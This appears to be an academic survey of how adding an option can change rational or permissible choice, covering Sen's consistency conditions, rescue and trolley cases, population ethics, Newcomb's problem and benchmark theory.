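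Sarah's moral view violates beta but not alpha. It permits both options on the smaller menu, but on the larger one it permits only building the high-standards factory or building no factory. The holiday example has the same structure, with the safari with $50 corresponding to the high-standards factory and the scuba trip to no factory. But once Sarah chooses among the permissible options by profit, her moral view's violation of beta causes her choices to violate alpha.

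We could try to defend alpha by including the high-standards alternative in the description of the low-standards factory, so that the low-standards factory counts as a different option on each menu. But this again describes options by their menu, and alpha then rules out nothing. We could instead describe each option by its moral status in Sarah's eyes. She would then be choosing between "opening a factory permissibly" and "opening nothing" on one menu, and between "opening a factory wrongly" and "opening nothing" on the other.

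One problem is that this implies Sarah cares about doing what is permissible because it is permissible, when she may well care directly about the workers. Another is that it is controversial in moral psychology whether good people are moved by the thought that an act is permissible, and a condition of consistency shouldn't depend on the answer.

The other problem arises if Sarah has to decide jointly with Hasan, who thinks a low-standards factory is acceptable even when a better one is possible. If two collectors disagree about whether a vase is a genuine Ming, we can still compare their preferences by asking each what they would prefer if it were genuine and if it were fake. We cannot ask Sarah what she would prefer if it were permissible to open the low-standards factory when a high-standards one is available, because on her view that is impossible. Descriptions that include moral status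 would therefore make it hard to compare the preferences of people who disagree about ethics, and such comparisons are a large part of what preferences are for in decision theory.

Many moral views hold that an act can be wrong because of what the agent could have done instead. On these views, Sarah's moral beliefs can be coherent even though the low-standards factory is better for the workers than nothing, whatever else she could do. Her beliefs would be incoherent if only results determined what is permissible, but rejecting all these views just to protect alpha would beg the question.

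### Choosing for reasons

Dietrich and List describe the options coarsely and put the detail into how the agent sees them. In their model, an agent notices some properties of each option and ignores others, then takes the option whose noticed properties it likes best. The agent's ranking of bundles of properties never changes, but the menu can still affect the choice by changing which properties the options have or which properties the agent notices.

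One of their characters, Polite Pauline, avoids taking the last fruit of any kind and otherwise prefers bigger fruit. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple. If someone adds another big banana, neither banana is the last, so she takes a banana. An option she used to reject has become permissible, which violates alpha. But she noticed the same properties both times, and both times she ranked a small fruit she could take politely above a big one she couldn't.

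Weak-willed William is normally as polite as Pauline, and he too takes an apple from the original basket. But if someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear, the smell of chocolate makes him forget about politeness and he takes the only banana. Pauline would still take an apple, since adding the pear doesn't make it polite to take the banana. Dietrich and List suggest that choices like Pauline's often show a sophisticated kind of rationality, while changes in what an agent notices often reflect the agent's limits. For example, people respond differently to the same medical programme when it is described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Dietrich and List do not claim that either pattern is always rational or always irrational.

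This account explains more than redescription by menu does, as long as we restrict the properties it can use. If "being the banana in this particular basket" counted as a property, the model would fit every possible choice function, just as redescription by menu does. Dietrich and List compare the choice of properties to the background assumptions behind any scientific theory. A theorist who adds a new property for every awkward choice is acting much like the nineteenth-century astronomers who protected Newton's theory from Mercury's irregular orbit by positing an unseen planet, Vulcan.

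Even a sensible list of properties may allow two explanations of the same behaviour. Another guest might grab the last banana after the pear appears because he believes that hosts who serve chocolate have waived the usual manners. His choices match William's, but he is following a norm that depends on the menu, whereas William is failing to follow one. To tell the two explanations apart, Dietrich and List would consider what the guests say about their reasons, their physiological responses, and which explanation is simpler. This supports Sen's view that the choices alone do not settle the matter.

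### A test without alpha or beta

Even so, it might be possible to criticise some choices without first judging the agent's values. In *Rational choice*, Arif Ahmed starts from the premise that a charge of irrationality ought to give a person a reason to change that she herself can recognise. He calls her choices rational if no sequence of decisions could lead her to an outcome that she would have rejected in a single choice from all the outcomes the sequence makes available. The drinker who wants one glass of wine but ends up with none or two fails this test, and he can see what is wrong. Someone who passes always ends up with something she finds acceptable, so a critic cannot give her a reason to change that she would recognise.

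Choices that satisfy both alpha and beta always pass the test, but Ahmed shows that passing requires neither property. Imagine someone who would accept fruit or ice cream from a menu of fruit, ice cream and cheese. When offered only two of them, she takes fruit over ice cream, ice cream over cheese, and cheese over fruit. She violates alpha, because removing the cheese makes ice cream impermissible. However we divide the three desserts into smaller menus, at least one contains ice cream, and from any menu with ice cream she takes ice cream or fruit. If she picks such a menu, she gets something she would accept from the full menu. Ahmed concedes that her tastes are odd but denies that they are irrational.

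Whether she gets what she wants depends on how she plans. Suppose one trolley carries fruit and ice cream, and another carries fruit and cheese. She knows that she would take fruit from the first and cheese from the second. If she compares only those two results, she prefers cheese, so she goes to the second trolley and gets the one dessert she would have rejected from the full menu. If she instead asks which results are acceptable given everything available, she goes to the first trolley and has fruit. Ahmed blames the bad result on the method of comparing only the results she expects, since she can avoid it by changing her method and keeping her tastes. Most decision theorists would treat it as evidence against her tastes.

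The test does require gamma, because if an option is permissible in each of two menus but not in the two combined, an agent who must first choose between the menus may end up with that option whichever menu it picks. But satisfying gamma is not enough to pass. The table applies the test to the cases in this section, with outcomes described only as slices, holidays, payoffs and factories. For E-admissibility, the table uses Ahmed's extension of the test to gambles.

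| Choices | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Ahmed's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option on an ordering | yes | yes | yes | pass |
| Fruit, ice cream and cheese | no | yes | yes | pass |
| Two safaris and one scuba trip | yes | no | yes | pass |
| Two safaris and two scuba trips | yes | no | yes | fail |
| E-admissibility with a safe 6 | yes | no | no | fail |
| Second-largest slice | no | yes | no | fail |
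| Sarah's moral view | yes | no | yes | pass |
| Sarah's choices | no | yes | yes | fail |

Adding a scuba trip with $50 changes the result because a sequence can now separate each plain holiday from the same holiday with spending money, which beats it. Suppose one shop sells the safari with the money and the plain scuba trip, while another sells the scuba trip with the money and the plain safari. Whichever shop she picks, maximality then permits her to book the plain holiday sold there, although it would permit neither plain holiday if all four options were available at once. So maximality sometimes fails the test, even though it never violates alpha.

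The polite guest also fails Ahmed's test. Suppose he must choose between a plate with the small and medium slices and a plate with the small and large ones. He ends up with the small slice either way, although he would have taken the medium one from all three. This probably would not persuade him to give up his manners. He would say that he never wanted a medium slice taken rudely, and Ahmed's test assumes that outcomes include everything the agent cares about. We must therefore decide how to describe the outcomes before applying the test, which brings back the dispute about redescription.

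Others will think the test is too permissive. Derek Parfit imagined a man who preferred agony on a future Tuesday to mild pain on any other day, and called him irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain. A consistent version of this man, who ignores Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays, can pass the test. Ahmed accepts this, since nobody could show the man that he was wrong by his own standards. But Parfit thought the standards themselves were bad, and a test of whether someone's choices serve his ends doesn't assess that.

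In Sarah's case, the result depends on how her moral view treats options she has already given up. Suppose one site allows her to build a low-standards factory or nothing, and another requires her to build a factory with either low or high standards. If she considers only the options still open at the site she chooses, she will build a low-standards factory at the first or a high-standards factory at the second, although she would have built nothing if she had faced all three options at once. But she may think she has no right to open a low-standards factory at the first site after passing over the second, where she could have treated the workers properly. She would then build nothing at the first site, and the conflict would disappear.

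## Can an added option change what morality permits?

The case of Sarah's factories has the same structure as a rescue puzzle that goes back to an example Derek Parfit published in 1982. The rescue puzzle is harder to dismiss because the added option can result in a child's death.

### One child or two

Ruth comes across two children in mortal danger. At first she can either do nothing or save one child and lose both her arms. Either seems permissible, since few people think she must give up her arms for a stranger. Then she gains the option of saving both children, again by losing both arms. She may still do nothing, because the sacrifice is as large as before. But saving only one child now seems wrong, because she could save the other too without losing anything more.

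So C({nobody, one}) = {nobody, one}, but C({nobody, one, two}) = {nobody, two}. This violates beta and satisfies alpha.

In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), Joe Horton considers a bad person who dislikes one of the children. Suppose Ruth is such a person, willing to save the other child but not both. With two options, she could permissibly save the child she likes. When saving both is added as a third option, the only permissible action she is willing to take is to save nobody.

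The worst permissible action still saves no children, and the best now saves two instead of one. The added option makes things worse only in the sense that an agent who always acts permissibly but refuses to save both children can end up saving fewer than before. Ruth, for example, goes from saving one child to saving none.

Horton connects these judgements with the principle that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, we ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one. It follows that Ruth ought to save nobody rather than one. Horton finds this implausible, because the best moral view would surely not discourage her from saving a child.

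He keeps the principle and denies that Ruth may do nothing. The loss of her arms would normally excuse her, but she is willing to lose them to save one child, so she cannot reasonably appeal to that loss. She therefore ought to save both children, and if she will not, she ought to do the next best thing and save one. Someone who is unwilling to save either child may still do nothing. By the same reasoning, a willing Ruth must save one child when she can save only one, so adding the option to save both improves her worst permissible action from saving one child to saving two.

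Pummer (2019) raises two difficulties for Horton's view in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. The first is that nobody ever goes beyond the call of duty by making a sacrifice for others, because anyone who makes the sacrifice was willing to make it and so was required to. Horton knows this, and could reply that people go beyond duty in what they are willing to do. The second difficulty concerns two people who keep their arms and let the children die. One was willing to make the sacrifice throughout but loved her arms too much, while the other never considered it. Horton's view implies that only the first, more generous person acted wrongly.

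Pummer rejects the principle instead. Suppose someone can save a hundred children, or save the same hundred and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Either rescue would make her fall into a pit of red-hot coals and die in agony. Surely she may do nothing, and it seems wrong to save the hundred while needlessly letting the other child lose a foot. Horton's principle then implies that if she is not going to save the foot, she ought to let the hundred children die, which seems absurd.

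The alternative relies on *conditional obligations*, which concern what someone ought to do given that she will not do something else. For example, a man ought not to murder, but if he is going to, he ought to do it gently. Pummer adds conditional permissions. Once we set aside the option the agent will not take, she may take the morally best of the remaining options, or any that was permissible to begin with. If Ruth is not going to save both children, she may therefore save one or nobody. With three children, if she is not going to save all three, she may save two or nobody, but not just one.

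An available option can affect what an agent may do even if she will not take it. Suppose Ruth could give up her arms to save a child's left arm, or give them up to save that arm and another child's life. If she could save only the arm, doing so might be permissible. But when she could also save the life, saving only the arm may be so disrespectful to the other child that it is worse than doing nothing. In that case, Pummer thinks, she has no conditional permission to save only the arm, even given that she will not carry out the better rescue.

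Philosophers have proposed other solutions. Pummer reports that Jeff McMahan calls saving one child wrong, because Ruth ought to do something else, but not impermissible, because it is better than saving nobody, which she may do. Pummer finds it hard to see how an act could be wrong without being impermissible. Daniel Muñoz, in a manuscript called *Better to Do Wrong*, challenges the assumption that a wrong act is always morally worse than a permissible one. Rejecting that assumption would explain how saving one child can be wrong yet morally better than saving nobody, which is permissible.

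One could also deny that saving only one child is wrong. Pummer acknowledges that some non-consequentialists, who think morality depends on more than results, reject the claim that we must do much more good rather than much less when the sacrifice is the same. Their position is easier to accept if Ruth must choose between saving one child and saving five others, since saving the five would mean letting the one die, but in the original case leaving the second child to die benefits nobody.

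| View | Permissible from two options | Permissible from three | If Ruth will not save two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judgements plus Horton's principle | nobody, one | nobody, two | she ought to save nobody |
| Horton's answer, for a willing Ruth | one | two | she ought to save one |
| Pummer's conditional permissions | nobody, one | nobody, two | she may save one or nobody |
| Saving one is not wrong | nobody, one | nobody, one, two | she may save one or nobody |

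Pummer's view seems the most plausible of these, since it keeps both judgements about the three options and doesn't imply that Ruth should let a child die. But it does not make saving one child permissible. If Ruth refuses to do anything wrong, whatever the alternative, she will still save nobody, so conditional permissions help only agents that are also guided by them.

The problem also arises in everyday giving. *Effective altruism for everyone* (Horton and Pummer, 2017) defends the view that anyone who gives to charity should give where the money does the most good, even if giving nothing is permissible. On this view, a permissible donation can become wrong when a more effective charity opens. A donor who would give only to the first charity would then have to keep the money to act permissibly.

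### A lesser harm in place of a greater one

An added option can also make a forbidden act permissible. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and Ruth can stop it only by throwing a bystander, Dan, in front of it, which would paralyse him. Most people think she may not do it, because she would be using his body as a means of saving the five. Now add a switch that would turn the trolley onto Dan, killing him and saving the five. If the switch were her only way to save them, most people would think she may use it, because Dan's death would be a side effect. When she can do either, they think she may throw Dan but may not turn the trolley, because throwing him saves the same five people and harms him less.

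Frances Kamm named this *secondary permissibility*. Under her principle, if we may permissibly do one act, we may instead do another that is better for the person we harm, even if the second act would be impermissible as our only option.

Secondary permissibility violates alpha because Ruth may throw Dan when she can also turn the trolley, but not when her only other option is to do nothing. If we assume that she may always do nothing, these judgements also violate beta. Turning the trolley and doing nothing are both permissible when she can't throw Dan, but once she can, doing nothing remains permissible and turning the trolley does not.

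Whether the permissible actions get worse depends on whose interests we consider and which option is added. If Ruth can already throw Dan and then gains the switch, the worst permissible action for Dan changes from leaving him unharmed to paralysing him. The best for him is unchanged, because she may still do nothing. For the five, the best permissible action improves from letting them die to saving them. If Ruth starts with the switch and then gains the option of throwing Dan, the worst permissible action for him improves from killing him to paralysing him.

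One worry is that Ruth could gain permission to throw Dan just by bringing a switch within reach, even if she would never use it. Pummer (2022), in *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility*, suggests a limit based on what Ruth would otherwise do, inspired by work by Kerah Gordon-Solmon. If she would leave Dan unharmed rather than turn the trolley, the switch arguably gives her no permission to throw him. On an extended version of Kamm's principle, permission depends instead on what she or others could do. Pummer's limit seems right, but it means that what is permissible depends on what Ruth would do if she didn't throw Dan, as well as on the option set.

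Philosophers also disagree about why the substitution is permissible. A simple explanation is that Ruth could permissibly have turned the trolley if she had had no other way to save the five, and throwing Dan harms him less. Peter Graham found a counterexample. Suppose Ruth can save the five either by killing Dan as a means or by paralysing him as a means, and Dan would consent to being killed only if there were no other way. Killing him would have been permissible if it had been the only way, because he would have consented, but it doesn't follow that she may paralyse him without his consent.

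A better explanation uses two conditions. A harm must be *proportionate*, meaning not too large given the good it achieves and how it achieves it. It must also be *necessary*, meaning that the agent has no proportionate way of achieving the same good with less harm. Throwing Dan is normally disproportionate, but this no longer rules it out if a proportionate alternative would achieve the same good and harm him more. Turning the trolley is then unnecessary, and so impermissible.

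Pummer thinks this explanation gives too little weight to the difference between using Dan and harming him as a side effect. He appeals to *contrastive consent*. A homeowner might say, "Don't come in, but if you're going to, take off your shoes." She has not agreed to the visit, but she has waived any further complaint that the visitor came in without shoes rather than with them. Dan can likewise refuse to be harmed but agree to be thrown rather than run over. If he doesn't agree even to that, Pummer thinks, throwing him remains impermissible and turning the trolley becomes permissible again. Pummer's explanation doesn't restore alpha, because Dan could give the same contrastive consent when there is no switch, and Ruth still could not permissibly throw him.

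Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, replies that people almost never give such consent, and that Ruth doesn't need it. If Dan had no preference between paralysis and death, she could surely choose to paralyse him. At most, a preference for being run over might make it wrong to throw him, and even that would not matter if throwing him would only break his arm. Graham also denies that harming someone as a means is in itself worse than harming them as a side effect. He imagines two buttons, each certain to save the five. One has a tiny chance of killing a bystander as a side effect, and the other has the same tiny chance of paralysing a different bystander as a means. Pressing the button that risks paralysis seems clearly better.

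Another case makes the explanation based on harm look simpler. Suppose that turning the trolley would kill Dan and another bystander, while throwing Dan would only paralyse him, and he refuses contrastive consent. Pummer agrees that Ruth may throw him, but has to explain this by the duty Dan would have, if the choice were his, to be thrown rather than let the trolley kill them both. The account based on proportionality and necessity explains this case and the original one in the same way.

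Other critics reject the principle itself. *Against substitutive harm* disputes the claim that the victims end up no worse off than they would otherwise permissibly have been. The objection has some force in Dan's case. Once Ruth can throw him, she may no longer turn the trolley, so killing him is not a permissible alternative. If she may also do nothing, the permissible alternative leaves him unharmed. But without the principle, Ruth would be permitted to kill Dan to save the five but not to paralyse him to save them. *Why Kamm's Principle of Secondary Permissibility Cannot Save the Doctrine* (2015) concerns a similar problem for the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as harder to justify than harm as a side effect. The doctrine may permit killing several people as a side effect while forbidding killing fewer of them as a means. Its supporters can appeal to Kamm's principle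 to address this problem, but the paper argues that this does not rescue the doctrine.

### Adding people

Population ethics is the study of how to evaluate choices that affect who will exist. In the following example, a life with welfare above zero is worth living, and a life at 1 or 2 is barely worth living.

| Population | Welfare of its members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
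| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 100, and 990 people at 1 | 1,990 | 1.99 |
| E | 1,000 people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

Suppose a government can bring about either A or A+. A+ seems permissible, because it adds people whose lives are worth living and makes nobody worse off. Then E becomes available. It has as many people as A+, higher total wellbeing and no inequality, so A+ no longer seems permissible. But many people also think that E is impermissible when A is available, because it replaces a few excellent lives with many that are barely worth living. If we accept all these judgements, A is the only permissible choice of the three.

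The judgements are inconsistent when read as claims about which populations are better or worse. Parfit (1996) points out that a population cannot be worse than A if it is better than something that is not worse than A. He called this inconsistency the Mere Addition Paradox. The *Repugnant Conclusion* is the view that some huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a thriving one.

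Since a choice function need not come from a ranking, judgements about permissibility might avoid the paradox. *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics* shows that this works only if we give something up. Its main condition is *path independence*, which requires that if we split a menu into parts, keep the permissible options from each, and choose again among those, we always get the same result as choosing from the whole menu. Formally, C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)). If this condition fails, what is permissible depends on the order in which we consider the options, and anyone who controls the order can influence the choice.

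Path independence is a weaker requirement than a complete ranking. It allows the pattern in Ruth's rescue. Stewart's example of this pattern is a couple for whom having a child with a mild disability might become impermissible once they could have the same child without it. Neither Stewart nor Meacham, who offers his own solution to the paradox, thinks that this kind of dependence on the available options is an objection in itself.

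Our judgements about the three populations violate path independence. If we first compare A+ with E, only E survives, and when we then compare E with A, only A survives. If we first compare A with E, only A survives, and when we then compare A with A+, A+ is permissible. So A+ is impermissible on one path and permissible on the other. To keep path independence, we must give up one of the judgements about pairs. Stewart shows that if we keep the judgements that A+ is permissible when the alternative is A, and that only E is permissible when the choice is between A+ and E, we must accept a weak form of the Repugnant Conclusion, on which E is permissible in a choice between A and E.

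Path independence is equivalent to alpha together with *Aizerman's axiom*, which requires that removing only impermissible options from a menu never makes another impermissible option permissible. The judgements about the populations satisfy alpha but violate this axiom, because removing the impermissible option E makes A+ permissible. In Ruth's case, by contrast, the option that makes saving one child wrong is permissible.

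Johann Frick defends choosing only A from A, A+ and E by arguing that A+ is unjust when E is available, but not when A is the only alternative. Stewart replies that using a different ranking for every menu, like redescribing options by their menu, would justify any choices. He also notes that, on Frick's view, A+ is already unjust if the government knows it will be offered E later. The government then may not choose A+ over A, so the judgement that adding people is permissible fails even when the choice is only between A and A+.

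The paradox does not need all of path independence. Cato (2024), in *Acyclic population ethics and menu-dependent relations*, derives it from two weaker conditions:

- *Weak alpha*: if x is permissible in {x, y, z} and in {x, y}, it is permissible in {x, z}.
- *Property delta*: if two options are both permissible in a menu, neither is the only permissible option in a larger menu.

Permitting only A from the three violates delta, because A and A+ are both permissible when they are the only two options. Permitting A+ violates weak alpha, because A+ is permissible against A but not against E. Permitting E also violates weak alpha, because E is permissible against A+ but not against A. Some option must be permissible, so we must reject delta or weak alpha. *Population paradoxes without transitivity* likewise argues that the paradoxes return when we ask which options are permissible instead of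 which are better.

However, Cato also shows that we can keep the judgements about pairs if we keep alpha and give up delta. On the theory he constructs, one population is better than another of the same size if its total is higher, and better than a larger one if its average is higher and the larger one does not merely add people to it. Maximality then determines what is permissible. E is better than A+ because its total is higher, and A is better than E because its average is higher. A and A+ are unranked because A+ only adds people. The theory therefore permits both A and A+ when they are the only options, but only A when E is also available. Its rankings contain no cycles, since a better population is never larger and the total decides between populations of equal size.

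Cato proves a result that partly answers Stewart's complaint about menu-dependent rankings. A choice function satisfies alpha exactly when we can derive it from rankings that vary with the menu but are *nested*: if x is at least as good as y in a larger menu, it is also at least as good in any smaller menu containing both. Frick's choices fit this restriction, so defending them doesn't require rankings that can vary freely enough to justify any choice.

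The theory can favour creating a life that is not worth living. Suppose one person has a welfare of 97, and we must add either three people at 1 or one person at −1. Adding the three would lower the average to 25, while adding the one would lower it only to 48, so the theory favours adding the one. Cato can avoid this by comparing the worst-off people instead of the averages. But any version that keeps the judgements about A, A+ and E implies that "better than" is not transitive, because A is better than E and E is better than A+, while A is not better than A+.

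Whether adding E makes the permissible choices worse depends on whether we compare populations by total or average welfare. The highest total welfare among the permissible choices falls from 1,990 to 1,000, while the lowest stays at 1,000. The lowest average rises from 1.99 to 100, and the highest stays at 100. A government that would have chosen A+ but acts only permissibly now chooses A, so 990 people whose lives would have been worth living never exist. On Cato's theory, this is not a change for the worse, because A is not worse than A+.

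## Can an added option hurt an agent that others predict or respond to?

When Ruth gained the option of saving both children, saving just one had the same result as before. But if other people know what an agent can do, an added option may change how they act, and the agent's old actions may then lead to worse results.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is almost always right puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if she predicts that the agent will take both.

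Suppose the agent can take only the opaque box. The predictor can hardly get this wrong, so the box contains the million and the agent receives it. Now suppose the agent can also take both boxes, and the predictor knows this before she predicts. How much the agent can expect to receive now depends on how it decides.

*Causal decision theory* permits the actions with the highest expected value, counting only what each action would cause. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so the agent uses the same probability, p, of finding the million for both actions. Taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so it is the only permissible action.

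*Evidential decision theory* permits the actions with the highest expected value when the agent calculates the probabilities for each action on the assumption that it takes that action. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, so the only permissible action is to take just the opaque box. The same result holds for much less accurate predictors. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the values at 75% accuracy as $750,000 and $251,000, and the two actions are equal in value only at 50.05% accuracy.

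*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (Benford, 2009) quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, but that people split about evenly on which answer is right. Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box.

| Situation | Causal theorist's expected result | Evidential theorist's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the opaque box is available | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
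| Both boxes are available, and the predictor knows it | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes become available after the predictor has filled the opaque one, and she did not expect it | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

### Should the agent regret the offer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses almost exactly this case in *Harmful Options*. He claims that an ideally rational agent that could at first take only the opaque box should not regret gaining the option to take both. An agent that does regret it is in conflict with its own way of making decisions, because it expects to choose the worse action once it is available. Yudkowsky intends this as an argument against causal decision theory, since an agent that would leave the transparent box alone seems to have no reason to regret the offer.

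That is true if the predictor never makes mistakes. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the offer costs the evidential theorist $10,000 on average, even though she makes the choice Yudkowsky thinks is right. Before the offer, she had only one possible choice to predict, but now the predictor occasionally gets it wrong and leaves the box empty. The evidential theorist could sensibly want the old option set back even if she fully trusts her own judgement.

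A causal theorist can reply that the offer also changed the contents of the box. In the last row of the table, the predictor filled the opaque box believing that the agent could take nothing else. The million is there whatever the agent does, so both theories permit only taking both boxes, and everyone gains $1,000. The extra option hurts the agent only when the predictor responds to it. Yudkowsky describes an agent who is "initially forced" to take one box and then gets the second option, which leaves it unclear whether the predictor responds to the added option.

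Causal theorists also blame the predictor rather than the choice. Schwarz accepts that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars and that most people who take both leave with $1,000. He still thinks taking both is rational, because it guarantees $1,000 more than the alternative would have paid. On this view, the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Followers of any theory could face a similar problem because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, someone could always set up a game that pays people for using a rival theory.

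However, the causal theorist has a reason to get rid of the option herself. Before the prediction, having the transparent box removed would cause the opaque box to contain the million, so she should be willing to pay up to $989,000 to have it removed. After the prediction, she would pay up to $1,000 to get it back. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that most decision theorists do not find this kind of reversal a compelling objection to causal decision theory, because her commitment affects the contents of the opaque box only if she makes it before the prediction.

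Evidential decision theory has the same problem when both boxes are transparent. Once the agent can see the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that the million is missing, so the theory permits only taking both. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. Before looking, an evidential theorist would pay to be unable to take both boxes. So neither theory guarantees that an agent will welcome an added option.

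The causal theorist might still have a reason to take only one box. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may be unable to tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. Taking only the opaque box inside the simulation causes the predictor to fill it. If the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half, taking only the opaque box gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real, for an average gain of $499,500. Cooper and colleagues examine how far this idea extends to predictors that do not simulate anyone. They find that it works in many problems, but can fail when a tiny change in the agent's policy abruptly changes someone else's behaviour.

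### The adversarial offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer construct a case in which the predictor has taken nothing away from the agent, which makes her harder to blame. The predictor is a seller who offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. She and the buyer both believe that her prediction has a 75% probability of being right.

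Whichever box the buyer chooses has only a 25% chance of containing the $3. On average, the box is worth 75 cents and buying it loses him 25 cents, so an evidential theorist buys nothing.

A causal theorist, by contrast, reasons that at least one box contains $3, because the seller cannot have predicted that he would buy both. Let p₀ be his probability that she predicted no purchase, and p₁ and p₂ his probabilities that she predicted the first or the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more of containing $3. Before he chooses, that box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so buying nothing is impermissible.

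As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty, and he would switch to the other one if he could.

The trap needs the second box. If the seller offered only one, a causal theorist who was more than two-thirds sure that she had predicted a purchase would value the box at less than $1 and not buy it. With two boxes, the more he suspects that she predicted he would buy one, the better the other looks, so at least one always seems worth buying.

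In an extended version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He cannot commit on Monday to any choice on Tuesday. He knows that if the sale goes ahead he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so under causal decision theory he should pay. He is then certain to lose 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

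The seller needs very little skill at prediction, which weakens a possible objection from defenders of causal decision theory that a rational buyer would be too unpredictable for this to work. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The causal theorist still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys is worth about 95 cents on average. Most people are at least somewhat predictable, even when it hurts them. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people online and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost.

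Tossing a coin would help the buyer if the seller could not foresee the result. But causal decision theory never ranks the coin strictly above both boxes, and a seller who could see him toss it might empty the boxes in response. A more promising defence drops the assumption that the buyer has a single probability function. He might use several, including one on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second is. If he ranks each option by its lowest expected value, as Γ-maximin does, he buys nothing. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that is worth $1,000 more on every function.

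Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that orthodox causal decision theory needs substantial changes. Their argument seems stronger than the one from Newcomb's problem, because the buyer can still take his old action and it still costs him nothing. Someone who denies that such a seller could exist, or that a decision theory must handle her, will find it less convincing.

### Benchmark theory

Another problem for causal decision theory, from Andy Egan, led Ralph Wedgwood to propose a theory whose verdicts depend on the option set. In Egan's problem, a man can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like all psychopaths dead unless he is one himself, so pressing the button is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −90 if he is. Not pressing it is worth 0 either way. He is almost certain that only a psychopath would press it.

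Under causal decision theory, the agent should press if he currently thinks there is less than a 10% chance that he is a psychopath. This seems irrational to Egan and Wedgwood, since by pressing he would almost certainly be killing himself. But Wedgwood also thinks it is irrational to leave $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, so he does not want to adopt evidential decision theory.

Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, therefore compares an agent's options only within each *state of nature*, meaning a possible situation that the agent has no power to affect. The average value of the options in a state is the benchmark for that state. An option's score in the state is the amount by which it beats or misses the benchmark. The agent then averages these scores, using the probability of each state on the assumption that it takes the option:

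score of A = Σ P(state | A) × (value of A in the state − benchmark of the state)

Benchmark theory gives the answers Wedgwood wants in both Newcomb's problem and Egan's case. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $500 above the benchmark in each state and taking one is $500 below it, so the theory recommends taking both. In Egan's case, pressing the button scores −45 and not pressing it scores −5, so the theory recommends not pressing it.

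An added option can easily change an average. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* (Schwarz 2013) adds a third option, X, that is worse than the other two in either state. Choosing X gives the man no evidence about whether he is a psychopath.

| Option | Value if a psychopath | Value if not | Score without X | Score with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 | −45 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
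| X | −210 | −10 | n/a | between −110 and −10 |

Adding X lowers the benchmark from −45 to −100 if the man is a psychopath, but only from 5 to 0 if he is not. Pressing is strong evidence that he is a psychopath, so pressing gets most of the benefit from the lower benchmarks. Under the theory, he should now press. Adding an option that nobody would want has therefore moved him from an action worth 0 to one almost certainly worth −90, even though the outcomes of the original actions have not changed.

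Wedgwood saw this difficulty. He points out that dreadful options are always available, since anyone could give all their money to the politician they most despise, and that the mere availability of such options should not affect what is rational. He suggests that, when calculating the benchmark, the agent could exclude any option it is virtually certain it will never choose, and any that is *dominated*, meaning that another option is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

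The first exclusion fails if the man isn't sure he will avoid X. The second removes X, but Schwarz reports an objection from Rachael Briggs that it misses the real problem. If we add a state with negligible probability in which X is the best option, no option dominates X, yet the presence of X still shouldn't decide whether the man presses the button.

Schwarz also questions whether a benchmark theorist is entitled to exclude dominated options, because the theory sometimes recommends them. Suppose you and your twin must each press a red button, a green button or neither, and you are confident that you will both do the same. These are your payoffs:

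| Your choice | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

If you press neither, you get $60 whatever your twin does, which is more than green pays in any state. But the benchmarks are $40, $30 and $100 for the states where your twin presses red, green and neither, so if you assume your twin matches you, red scores −35, green −30 and neither −40. Green has the highest score, so under benchmark theory you should press it, even though it will almost certainly pay you nothing. Removing green at the start avoids this result, but the theory's scores give no reason to remove it.

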